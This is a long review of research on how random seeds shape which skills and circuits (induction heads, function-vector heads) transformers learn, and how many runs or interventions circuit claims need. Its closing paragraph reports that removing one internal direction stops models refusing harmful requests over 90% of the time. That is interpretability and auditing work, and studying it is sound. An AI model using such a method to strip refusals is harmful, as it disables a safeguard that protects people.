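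On standard question sets, accuracy hardly depended on the seed. The only two outliers were 410-million-weight models whose training loss had suddenly spiked. But models with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always choose the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5, which would mean the same answer to about five questions in eight if the models chose each of four options equally often. Some of the disagreement probably comes from questions that neither model can answer, so the disagreement doesn't show that the models work differently inside.

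### A pattern that some models never learn to repeat

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested the same models for specific skills. Their main prompt counts from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, so the correct next token is 9. They counted a model as having the skill if, at the end of training, it assigned the highest probability to 9.

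At the smaller sizes, only some seeds produced a model with this skill. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten models had it. Models that gained the skill kept it. The skill appeared at different times for different seeds, but on average it appeared earlier in larger models.

A right-or-wrong score on one prompt can only produce two groups. The probability of the correct token is more informative. In the plotted example, it stayed very low and then rose steeply between one checkpoint and the next. Most checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) apart, so the change might look gradual with more frequent checkpoints.

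The result for the larger models is also less general than it sounds, because Baherwani and colleagues compared several copying prompts at 410 million weights using only the seven of ten models that solved every prompt. They attribute the differences between runs to the starting weights, but each Pythia seed also changes the order and packing of the training text, so either could be responsible.

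### Moving attention between checkpoints

To find out what changes when the skill appears, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that solved the prompt with the one just before it. An attention head's output is the product SV, where S contains the attention shares and V the contents that the head moves. The researchers ran the earlier model on the prompt but replaced S in one head with S′, the shares from the later model, so that the head computed S′V and the rest of the model stayed the same.

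They repeated this for every head and recorded how much each replacement raised the probability of the correct token. They left out heads that only shifted attention to the first token of the prompt, which is common and has no clear connection to the task. Then they replaced the attention shares in the 16 most effective heads at the same time.

This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The earlier model therefore mainly needed to learn where to attend, and could already do nearly everything else the task required. One head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token it should copy, as in an induction head.

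The researchers chose the 16 heads using the same prompt on which they tested them, which may exaggerate the effect. When they used other copying prompts, the lists of top heads overlapped on average almost five times as much as random lists would, but in one model the overlap was barely above chance. The test also covers only models that acquired the skill, so it can't show that the unsuccessful models lacked only the right attention. Moving attention from a successful model into an unsuccessful one would be difficult, because heads in the same position may have different functions.

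Larger models may be more reliable because they have more heads. In artificial tasks where the correct attention pattern was known, adding heads consistently improved learning. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has an independent chance of learning the pattern. If that chance is 10%, at least one head will learn it 57% of the time in a model with eight heads, and 97% of the time in a model with 32.

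Even small models learned early to complete a word that had already appeared in the prompt. But at about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million weights), models trained from most seeds still could not infer that if John is giving something in a sentence about Mary and John, the recipient must be Mary.

### Hundreds of seeds on addition

Ten seeds can reveal differences but are too few to show how the outcomes are distributed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on addition, with 200 seeds at each size. The numbers had up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. To make longer sums learnable, the researchers marked each digit's position and had the network write its answer backward.

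All the smallest networks failed on the longer sums. Highly successful networks appeared suddenly at three layers, or at two heads per layer in six-layer networks. At many of the larger sizes, the results formed two clusters, and the share of successful networks grew gradually.

These gradual changes can look like a sudden jump. Suppose 30% of networks succeed at one size, 45% at the next and 60% at the one after. The success rate rises by 15 percentage points each time, but the most common outcome switches from failure to success at the last step. Someone who trained one network per size could see a sudden jump at any of these sizes, depending on the seed.

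The scoring could also have created the clusters, because a single wrong digit makes a 40-digit answer count as wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the highest loss on any token in each answer, which changes smoothly as a network improves, and still found two clusters.

The researchers also trained networks to count, with 250 seeds at each size. Single-layer networks were nearly perfect at the lengths they were trained on, but all of them failed on longer sequences. The cluster of failing networks disappeared at the largest widths and depths, which did not happen with addition. At intermediate sizes, making the networks wider sometimes reduced the share that succeeded, although the successful ones kept improving.

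### Eighty partial restarts of a language model

Training hundreds of language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a public model with about half a billion weights, and replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random ones. They then trained the whole model on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. They repeated this with 80 sets of random weights for each mixture.

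| Model | Share of multiple-choice data | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5% | Near 0% for most restarts |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10% | Two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or more |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | More than 20% | Around 25% or more for all restarts |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10% | Around 25% or more for all restarts |

Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so a model scoring near 0% is not answering in the required format. The split at 10% therefore mainly reflects whether a model has relearned that format, and much less what it knows.

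The clusters also appeared in the models' loss on the multiple-choice questions, where a statistical test rejected a distribution with a single peak. The ordinary training loss, the usual measure of training success, had only one peak and so did not reveal the two groups. The same problem arose in the cases of underspecification described earlier.

The larger model's greater reliability may be partly due to extra training rather than size, because it went through its training data five times and the smaller model only twice. The larger model also split into clusters when the share of multiple-choice data was lower, so it still had a threshold, but at a lower share.

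All 80 restarts also share most of their original weights. Models trained from scratch could differ more, or they could differ less if the split depends on having to repair a damaged model.

In another experiment, larger networks differed more from one another than smaller ones did. Zhao and colleagues trained networks from scratch to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the first auxiliary. The rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", and only the first rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

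The researchers also included statements for the networks to copy, and 90% of these had a structure that encourages the correct rule. Most three-layer networks scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule. The extra layers made each network more consistent and widened the differences between seeds.

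### What these tasks do not measure

None of these tasks compares in-context learning (ICL) with in-weights learning (IWL). The addition and counting tasks test whether a skill extends to longer inputs. The multiple-choice experiment mostly tests an answer format, and the grammar experiment compares two rules that are both stored in the weights.

The repetition task comes closest to testing whether the models use context, but a model that knows the order of the digits can predict 9 without copying anything. The word-completion prompt has the same problem, because a model could complete "attention" from memory. The attention patterns suggest that the models did copy, but a proper test of context use would use tokens in an unfamiliar order.

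The evidence from language models supports only the claim that, near a threshold, the seed can determine whether a model has a skill. No one has tested whether the seed can also determine if a language model relies on context or memory, as it can in the small-model experiments.

### When text produces an induction head

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, used a context probe. They gave models a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how strongly each attention head attended to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence. They trained models with 50 million to 350 million weights on a billion tokens of web text, and also included six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

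Induction heads began to form after about

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}C^{0.62}}$$

training steps, where B is the number of sequences per step and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. For the Pythia models, with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, this gives about 400 steps, or roughly 0.8 billion tokens. Doubling the length of the sequences cuts the number of steps by about a third.

Model size had no detectable effect on this time, although larger models were faster in the repetition experiment. Both results can be true because the formula describes when the best head starts to improve, while a correct answer may need several heads working together.

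Longer contexts sped up learning in these language models, whereas they delayed it in the artificial lookup task in *The emergence of sparse attention*. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer stretches of real text help because each training step covers more tokens and more repeated phrases, and that this outweighs the added difficulty of finding the right token.

The seed made little difference to when induction heads started to form. The researchers trained models with three seeds for each of six combinations of B and C, and the standard deviation of the starting time was between about 2% and 16%. These results are good evidence that models trained on ordinary text form induction heads at a predictable time.

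Whether an induction head forms at all depends on repetition in the data. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from real word-pair statistics and varied two quantities. Frequency, f, is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence. Reliability, r, is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In 60 models with different combinations, the boundary between forming an induction head and not forming one was approximately

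$$r=0.156\,f^{-0.378}.$$

If 10% of tokens are repeats, about 37% of those repeats need to have the same continuation. If half of the tokens are repeats, about 20% is enough. Reliability, the share of repeats with the same continuation, had more than twice as much influence as frequency, the share of tokens that are repeats. These two quantities are more exact than burstiness, which raises both in the handwritten-character task.

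In a further experiment near the boundary (f = 0.1, r = 0.3), an induction head formed only when the tokens followed a Zipf distribution and belonged to categories with similar neighbors. With much more repetition, neither property was needed, as long as each token influenced the next one.

The seed comparison did not include this artificial text, so it does not show whether different seeds lead to different outcomes near the boundary. The small-model experiments suggest that they would. Natural text contains more repeats as the context gets longer, and modern language models use contexts far longer than the 64 tokens in this experiment, so they probably train well inside the region where induction heads always form.

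### Fine-tuning changes the balance

An induction head lets a model copy from its context, but the model may still give an answer it remembers instead. The experiment described earlier from *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* tested this conflict in Gemini Nano 1, which has 1.8 billion weights. After fine-tuning, the model followed its prompt only half the time.

Fine-tuning had taught the model where six of the eight people lived. It followed the prompt for only two of those six, but for both of the people whose cities it had not learned. This fits the paper's theory that a network relies on recall where recall has become accurate.

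When the researchers replaced the invented city name Kjheergg with Toronto, the fine-tuned model almost always followed the prompt. A strange word may be harder to copy than a familiar one, so memory alone may not explain some of the failures. The experiment covers eight people and one fine-tuned model, and offers no evidence about seeds.

Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, fine-tuned four larger language models, with 1 billion to 8 billion weights, to translate from English into four languages and to do two other tasks. Most training inputs included a few solved examples, and they varied how closely those examples resembled the new problem.

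Models fine-tuned with randomly chosen examples gradually lost the ability to use their context. When a test prompt contained a closely related example, they did worse than models fine-tuned with no examples. Training on similar examples preserved this ability, but the translation models trained this way were usually weaker when nothing in the context was closely related, and they copied more from irrelevant examples. A mixture of random and similar examples, sometimes with one similar example among several random ones, worked well however closely the context was related to the test prompt.

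Malu and colleagues used three probes during training to see how this happened. They tested for in-weights learning (IWL) by checking whether a model gave the same output with random examples as with none. They tested for in-context learning (ICL) by adding a paraphrase of the test sentence with the correct translation and checking whether the model used it. They tested for blind copying by shuffling the translations so that none belonged to its sentence and checking whether the model copied an unrelated one.

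The ICL score fell steadily during training on random examples. This decline is more convincing because a model that translates well would also score highly on this probe, so better translation should have raised the score. The IWL probe is weaker evidence because it measures whether random examples change the output, not whether the model has learned the task.

These results agree well with the small-model experiments. Using context doesn't help a network during training if the examples there are never relevant, and there is less need to memorize if they always are. Reddy's network also learned both strategies from a mixture. But the error bars in *Contrast Matters* come from resampling the test sentences, so they don't measure how much the outcome varies between training runs.

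### Whether larger models escape the seed

Seeds plausibly matter less as models grow. All ten Pythia models at the two largest sizes solved the main repetition prompt, the largest counting networks all succeeded, and induction heads formed at nearly the same time regardless of seed. Models with hundreds of billions of weights might be so far above the size needed for any basic skill that they learn it whatever the seed.

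But each skill may have its own threshold. In the same experiments, models that reliably copied a word could still fail to identify the recipient in a sentence. Qwen2.5-1.5B was reliable with 10% multiple-choice data but not with less. In the grammar task, it was the larger networks that split into two groups. A larger model may therefore be reliable across seeds at every skill that divided smaller models, but still vary by seed on skills that are harder or that appear rarely in its training data.

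Small differences can also add up. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of acquiring each of 100 skills, independently of the others. Two models trained with different seeds would then have exactly the same skills only about 14% of the time.

Making a model larger could even bring it closer to the threshold between using context and memorizing. In the Markov-chain task, wider networks needed more chains before they generalized from pairs. A dataset diverse enough to make every small network generalize might therefore lead some larger networks to generalize and others to memorize.

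The available runs can't show how far scale reduces the seed's influence. The largest Pythia models trained from several seeds have 410 million weights. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten models with 7 billion weights each that another team trained, but the checkpoints are not public. The current evidence suggests that scale removes the seed's influence one skill at a time, and gives little reason to expect that influence to vanish altogether.

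## What one trained model can show about mechanism

A researcher who finds an induction head in one trained transformer might draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: that this checkpoint uses the head to answer, that the training recipe produces such heads, or that transformers in general learn them from data of this kind.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish an artifact, meaning one set of trained weights, from the procedure that produced it. The procedure includes the architecture, data, loss and method of drawing the starting weights. Most published results about BERT, an earlier language model, came from a few released checkpoints, so the researchers trained 25 more with different starting weights and data orders. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that most circuit analyses still study one model,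 often at one checkpoint.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint uses mechanism M | Probes and interventions on that checkpoint, with fresh inputs | Disabling M, along with any backups, changes nothing |
| This training recipe yields M | The same tests on many runs with independent seeds | Some runs use another mechanism |
| Transformers yield M on such data | The same tests across sizes, architectures and training settings, or a theory that predicts the results | A different size or learning rate leads to another mechanism |

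### Testing one checkpoint

Even the narrowest claim, about how one trained network works, requires probes that cover the strategies the network might be using. A network that relies on CIWL, for example, fails both standard probes. Interventions such as the task-vector swap in the Markov-chain networks give more direct evidence, but they also require enough trials.

He and colleagues calculated how many. They run a model on one prompt, replace the outputs of a few attention heads with those from another prompt, and check whether the answer follows the other prompt. Suppose the claim is that some pair of heads controls the answer more than 90% of the time. If the best pair succeeds with probability μ and the threshold is τ, then a test that wrongly accepts such claims at most 5% of the time needs on average at least

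$$\frac{\log 20}{\mu\log\frac{\mu}{\tau}+(1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}}$$

interventions. With τ at 90%, a pair that succeeds 95% of the time needs about 180, and a pair that succeeds 91% of the time needs about 5,200. In practice, the tests took 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

The researchers confirmed 220 of 223 such claims in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Showing that no smaller set of heads would work took more interventions, because they had to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all the pairs in one model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. A common shortcut is to measure every candidate set on the same 100 prompts and accept the claim if any set passes. When the claim was false by half a percentage point, this shortcut still led to acceptance 38% of the time.

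A confirmed set of heads may not be the only explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined a network with two hidden layers of three units, trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits that each did the whole task perfectly, and on average 536 ways to read each circuit as a series of logic gates. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several functions at once. Language models might therefore be less ambiguous, but they are too large for anyone to list all the possible explanations.

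The method of analysis adds more variation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) repeated a circuit search on one model and one task while varying reasonable choices, such as how to disable a component and which prompts to use. The resulting circuits scored 0.27 on its measure of instability, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. The circuits it found also behaved differently from one another, whereas *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) concludes that circuits with different structures can carry out the same computation.

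Some of this variation is avoidable. The method in *Certified Circuits* (2026) found circuits that overlapped by 97% on average when the researchers repeated the search 40 times on image-recognition tasks. This makes the analysis of one network repeatable, but it doesn't show whether networks trained from other seeds have similar circuits. Before attributing a difference between two networks' circuits to the training seed, a researcher should repeat the search within each network to measure how much the results vary because of the method alone.

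### How many runs a recipe needs

Suppose a share p of a recipe's runs end up using in-context learning (ICL) and the rest use recall. Two runs then agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

If p is one-half, they agree half the time. Two matching runs are therefore weak evidence that a recipe is reliable.

More matching runs narrow down how common the other outcome could be. If its true share is q, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

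$$q=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For each number of runs, the table also lists an experiment that used that many. The runs did not agree in every experiment. For example, the 64 runs split into two groups.

| Runs that all agree | Upper bound on the other outcome's share | An experiment of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | A typical circuit analysis |
| 2 | 78% | Singh and colleagues, on fading ICL |
| 3 | 63% | Chan and colleagues, on skewed data |
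| 6 | 39% | Reddy, on the two-layer network |
| 10 | 26% | Pythia models of one size |
| 25 | 11% | Sellam and colleagues, on BERT |
| 64 | 4.6% | Gibson and colleagues, on 94 Markov chains |

A researcher needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs in 10% of runs, and 299 runs for an outcome that occurs in 1% of them.

The bound covers only what varied between the runs. If every run used the same dataset, the bound does not apply to new datasets drawn in the same way. Likewise, a bound based on the 80 partial restarts of Qwen2.5-0.5B would apply to further restarts but not to models trained from scratch.

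Comparing two training recipes can take fewer runs than showing that one is reliable. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how three language models assign sentences to two classes using arbitrary labels in the prompt. They found a "gate", a signal that some label has already appeared twice, which makes other attention heads read the labels. They then trained small transformers from scratch to see when a gate forms. No gate formed in six runs where the correct answer always followed from the examples. In another version of the task, where the answer was unpredictable unless labels repeated, a gate formed in all four runs that learned the task.

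If the data made no difference, the chance of all four gates landing in the second group would be 1 in 210. This leaves out a fifth run in that group, which never learned the task. Counting it as a run without a gate raises the chance to 1 in 66, which is still good evidence that the data matter. But four successes out of four do not show that the second recipe is reliable, because even among runs that learn the task, up to 53% could lack a gate.

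### An average that describes no run

As in the handwritten-character experiments, an average can hide a split between runs. If half of the networks trained with one recipe score 100% on a context probe and the other half score 50%, which is chance, the average is 75%.

Changes in the average can mislead too. If the share of perfect networks rises from 50% to 60% and the rest stay at chance (50%), the average rises from 75% to 80%, which could be mistaken for a slight improvement in every network. Zhao and colleagues therefore reported the share of successful runs separately from the average score among those runs.

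Testing each network on more examples does not solve the problem, because it only measures the same networks more precisely. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap repeatedly draws random samples of both the trained models and the test examples and recalculates the average each time, so the spread of the results includes the variation between seeds. This is better than resampling only the test examples, but it still estimates an average. For the recipe that splits, it would give an interval around 75%, a score that no network has. Plotting every run would show the split.

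### Choosing which runs to examine

Researchers naturally examine networks in which the circuit of interest has formed. This is a reasonable way to find out how the circuit works, but not how often it forms or whether the ability depends on it.

Suppose 40 of 100 networks form an induction head and 38 of them pass the context probe, while 30 of the other 60 pass by some other means. A researcher who examines only the 40 with the head will see nearly all of them pass. The head will look essential, even though 30 of the 68 networks that pass don't have one. Such alternatives are possible, since a network trained on Markov chains learned to predict new chains even when its design ruled out an induction head.

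*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports all eight runs of a language model trained from different seeds, including three that failed. The failed runs had perplexities (a measure of prediction error) of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, compared with 19.0 to 19.7 for the others. The researchers identified the failures by quality alone, before measuring how easy each model was to interpret. This is a good way to select models because broken ones can look surprisingly easy to interpret, so choosing the clearest models could favor failures. With three failures in eight runs, the training recipe's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

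The same bias can arise when researchers choose heads within one model. If a head scores high on one set of prompts, part of that score may be due to chance. Gao and Gao chose their heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another. They measured the correct label's lead over the other label in nats, where each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. On the new prompts, disabling the heads that read the labels reduced this lead by 0.74 nats, while disabling random heads changed it by 0.02.

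### A circuit can be present without doing the work

Researchers usually identify an induction head by its attention pattern on repeated text. The pattern shows that the head can find an earlier match, but not that the model relies on the head for a particular task. Researchers usually test for that by ablation, which means disabling part of the network and measuring what changes.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to increase induction activity by changing the training data. They trained language models with about 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights on ordinary text, with or without short artificial snippets. Each snippet contained 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in their original order, in reverse, or in an order chosen by a coin toss. The chance of inserting one before a piece of ordinary text started at 50% and fell steadily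 to zero. All models of a given size had the same training budget.

At the two smaller sizes, adding the snippets made induction activity appear in earlier layers and in slightly more heads. The models did not become reliably better at learning from examples. At 1 billion weights, the model trained only on ordinary text did best on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list.

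The researchers then disabled the top 2% of heads in each layer by induction score and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. No layer had more than 24 heads, so this probably meant one head per layer. The table gives the relative change in average accuracy on the 19 tasks, with the effect of disabling random heads in parentheses.

| Training data | 130 million weights | 500 million weights | 1 billion weights |
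|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −19.5% (−4.0%) |
| With repeated snippets | −4.9% (+7.3%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |
| With reversed snippets | −5.3% (+5.3%) | −8.3% (−1.2%) | −12.9% (+0.7%) |
| With both kinds | −19.2% (0.0%) | −12.5% (0.0%) | −8.7% (−4.0%) |

Disabling induction heads always hurt performance more than disabling randomly chosen heads. The drop was largest in the models trained only on ordinary text. Sabry and Belz conclude that these models depended most on a few induction heads, and that training with the snippets produced more heads that could substitute for one another.

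The second conclusion is less secure. If the effect of disabling random heads is subtracted, the models trained with repeated snippets have the largest drop at 500 million weights, 14.1 points compared with 10.4 for those trained on ordinary text. The random heads are also a noisy comparison, since disabling them raised accuracy by 17% in one case.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows that a single random choice of heads can mislead. In an ablation test on a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, the first random set gave a score of 36%, but eight more sets averaged 8%. In another model of similar size, the choice hardly mattered. The paper recommends using at least five random sets whenever the effect is large or has an unexpected sign.

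### Two kinds of head with overlapping scores

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with another candidate, function-vector heads, whose combined output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. They studied 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights.

To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt with ten solved examples, so that it no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They scored the heads on 26 tasks and tested the effect of disabling them on 19 other tasks. To disable a head, they replaced its output with its average across tasks, which removes information about the current prompt while keeping the output in its usual range.

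Induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly distinct. In seven models, the top 2% of heads by one score did not overlap with the top 2% by the other, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, so disabling a larger group of induction heads would also disable many function-vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations while keeping the top 2% of heads of the other kind active. In models with more than 1 billion weights, disabling induction heads now did about as little harm as disabling random heads, but disabling function-vector heads still did considerable harm. Heads that rank in the top 2% on both scores stay active in both tests, so the tests don't measure their contribution.

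The two studies are compatible. Both used tasks from the same collection, but Sabry and Belz did not protect function-vector heads, so some of the harm they measured may have come from heads that act as both induction and function-vector heads. Their largest model was also at the bottom of the size range where Yin and Steinhardt saw the effect of induction heads disappear.

The answer also depends on what "in-context learning" means. When Yin and Steinhardt used Olsson and colleagues' looser, loss-based measure, disabling induction heads did more harm than disabling function-vector heads in most models above 345 million weights. Evidence that induction heads matter for that measure does not show that they matter for learning a task from examples.

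Heads with high induction scores can work against the behavior. When Gao and Gao disabled the 16 heads with the highest induction scores in Llama-3.2-3B, the correct label's lead grew by about one nat. These heads had been keeping other heads from reading the labels.

Disabling heads one at a time can also miss their joint effect. Disabling any one of 288 heads in the same model changed the lead by at most 0.12 nats. Disabling 24 of them together raised it by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. If disabling one head has little effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the head's circuit.

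### From one recipe to transformers in general

Training with more seeds cannot establish that transformers in general learn a mechanism from certain data, because all those runs share one architecture and one set of training choices. The result also has to hold when these change. Function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for learning from examples in all 12 models tested, from three families, which makes this a fairly strong general finding.

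Gao and Gao decided in advance what would count as the same circuit in another model. An intervention had to change the result in the same direction, though not necessarily by the same amount, with an error range that excluded zero, and a matched control had to have little effect. Most parts of the circuit met this standard in three models from different families. One exception was the link from the heads that detect repeated labels, through the gate, to the final answer, which affected behavior as expected only in Qwen3-4B. With one model per family, such a difference could come from the architecture, the training data or the seed.

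Knowing how much the seed matters helps to interpret these differences. He and colleagues found that recalling a country's capital took two heads in a model with 1.5 billion weights, but three in both a smaller and a larger model of the same family. This difference may not be due to size, because models that differed only in their seed also needed either two or three heads on another task, with a slightly stricter threshold.

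General claims are more likely to hold if they leave out details that vary between seeds. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests comparing circuits by what they do, where they are, when they form and how they connect to other parts. In nine Pythia models at each of four sizes, heads that attend to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps. Their location was less consistent: in the smallest models, they usually formed in either the third or fourth layer, depending on the seed. A claim about when these heads form would therefore apply to other seeds much better than a claim about a specific head in a specific layer.

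### When one run might be enough

Small networks trained with different seeds behaved differently only in a narrow range of settings near the diversity threshold. A single run would have been enough in the other settings, and it may also be enough for most training recipes.

The range is hard to locate. Even in the Markov-chain task, where researchers could count the chains, the threshold moved with learning speed and network size. Locating the range for natural text is harder because there is no single number of tasks to count.

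With six runs, a researcher could check for a nearby threshold by training two networks on the usual data, two on less diverse data and two on more diverse data. If all six use the same mechanism, the usual setting is probably not close to a threshold. If the networks trained on less diverse data differ, a threshold may be nearby. Both inferences assume that the mechanism changes in only one direction as diversity increases. Six matching runs at the usual setting would give a better estimate of the recipe's reliability but would not reveal a nearby threshold. With either design, the researcher should test several checkpoints, since a strategy that appears with every seed may still fade later in training.

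### Auditing a single model

Someone auditing one deployed model may not care what other seeds would have produced. Trott accepts that generalization is not a concern if the goal is to describe a single model. Thorough tests of that model are then the right evidence, and training 64 copies with different seeds would add little. Automated tools could also analyze each new model from scratch.

Auditors often rely on findings from other models or earlier checkpoints to decide where to look. Those findings can stop being true even within one training run. Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and gradually lost that behavior. He et al. followed a language model in which the smallest set of heads that controlled the answer grew from two to three and later shrank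 back to two, while its accuracy stayed about the same.

Some findings carry over from one model to another. Gao and Gao took 189 heads from the base version of Qwen3-4B and tested the same heads in the instruction-tuned version. With only these heads active at the final position, where the model gives its answer, the instruction-tuned model kept 79% of the lead it gained from the examples. With a random set of the same size, it kept none.

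Checking whether a finding still holds can take relatively few trials. He and colleagues tested whether a single direction in a model's internal vectors controls its refusal of harmful requests. In each of five models, 120 to 200 trials were enough to confirm that removing one direction prevents refusal more than 90% of the time. An auditor can repeat a test of that size on every new checkpoint.
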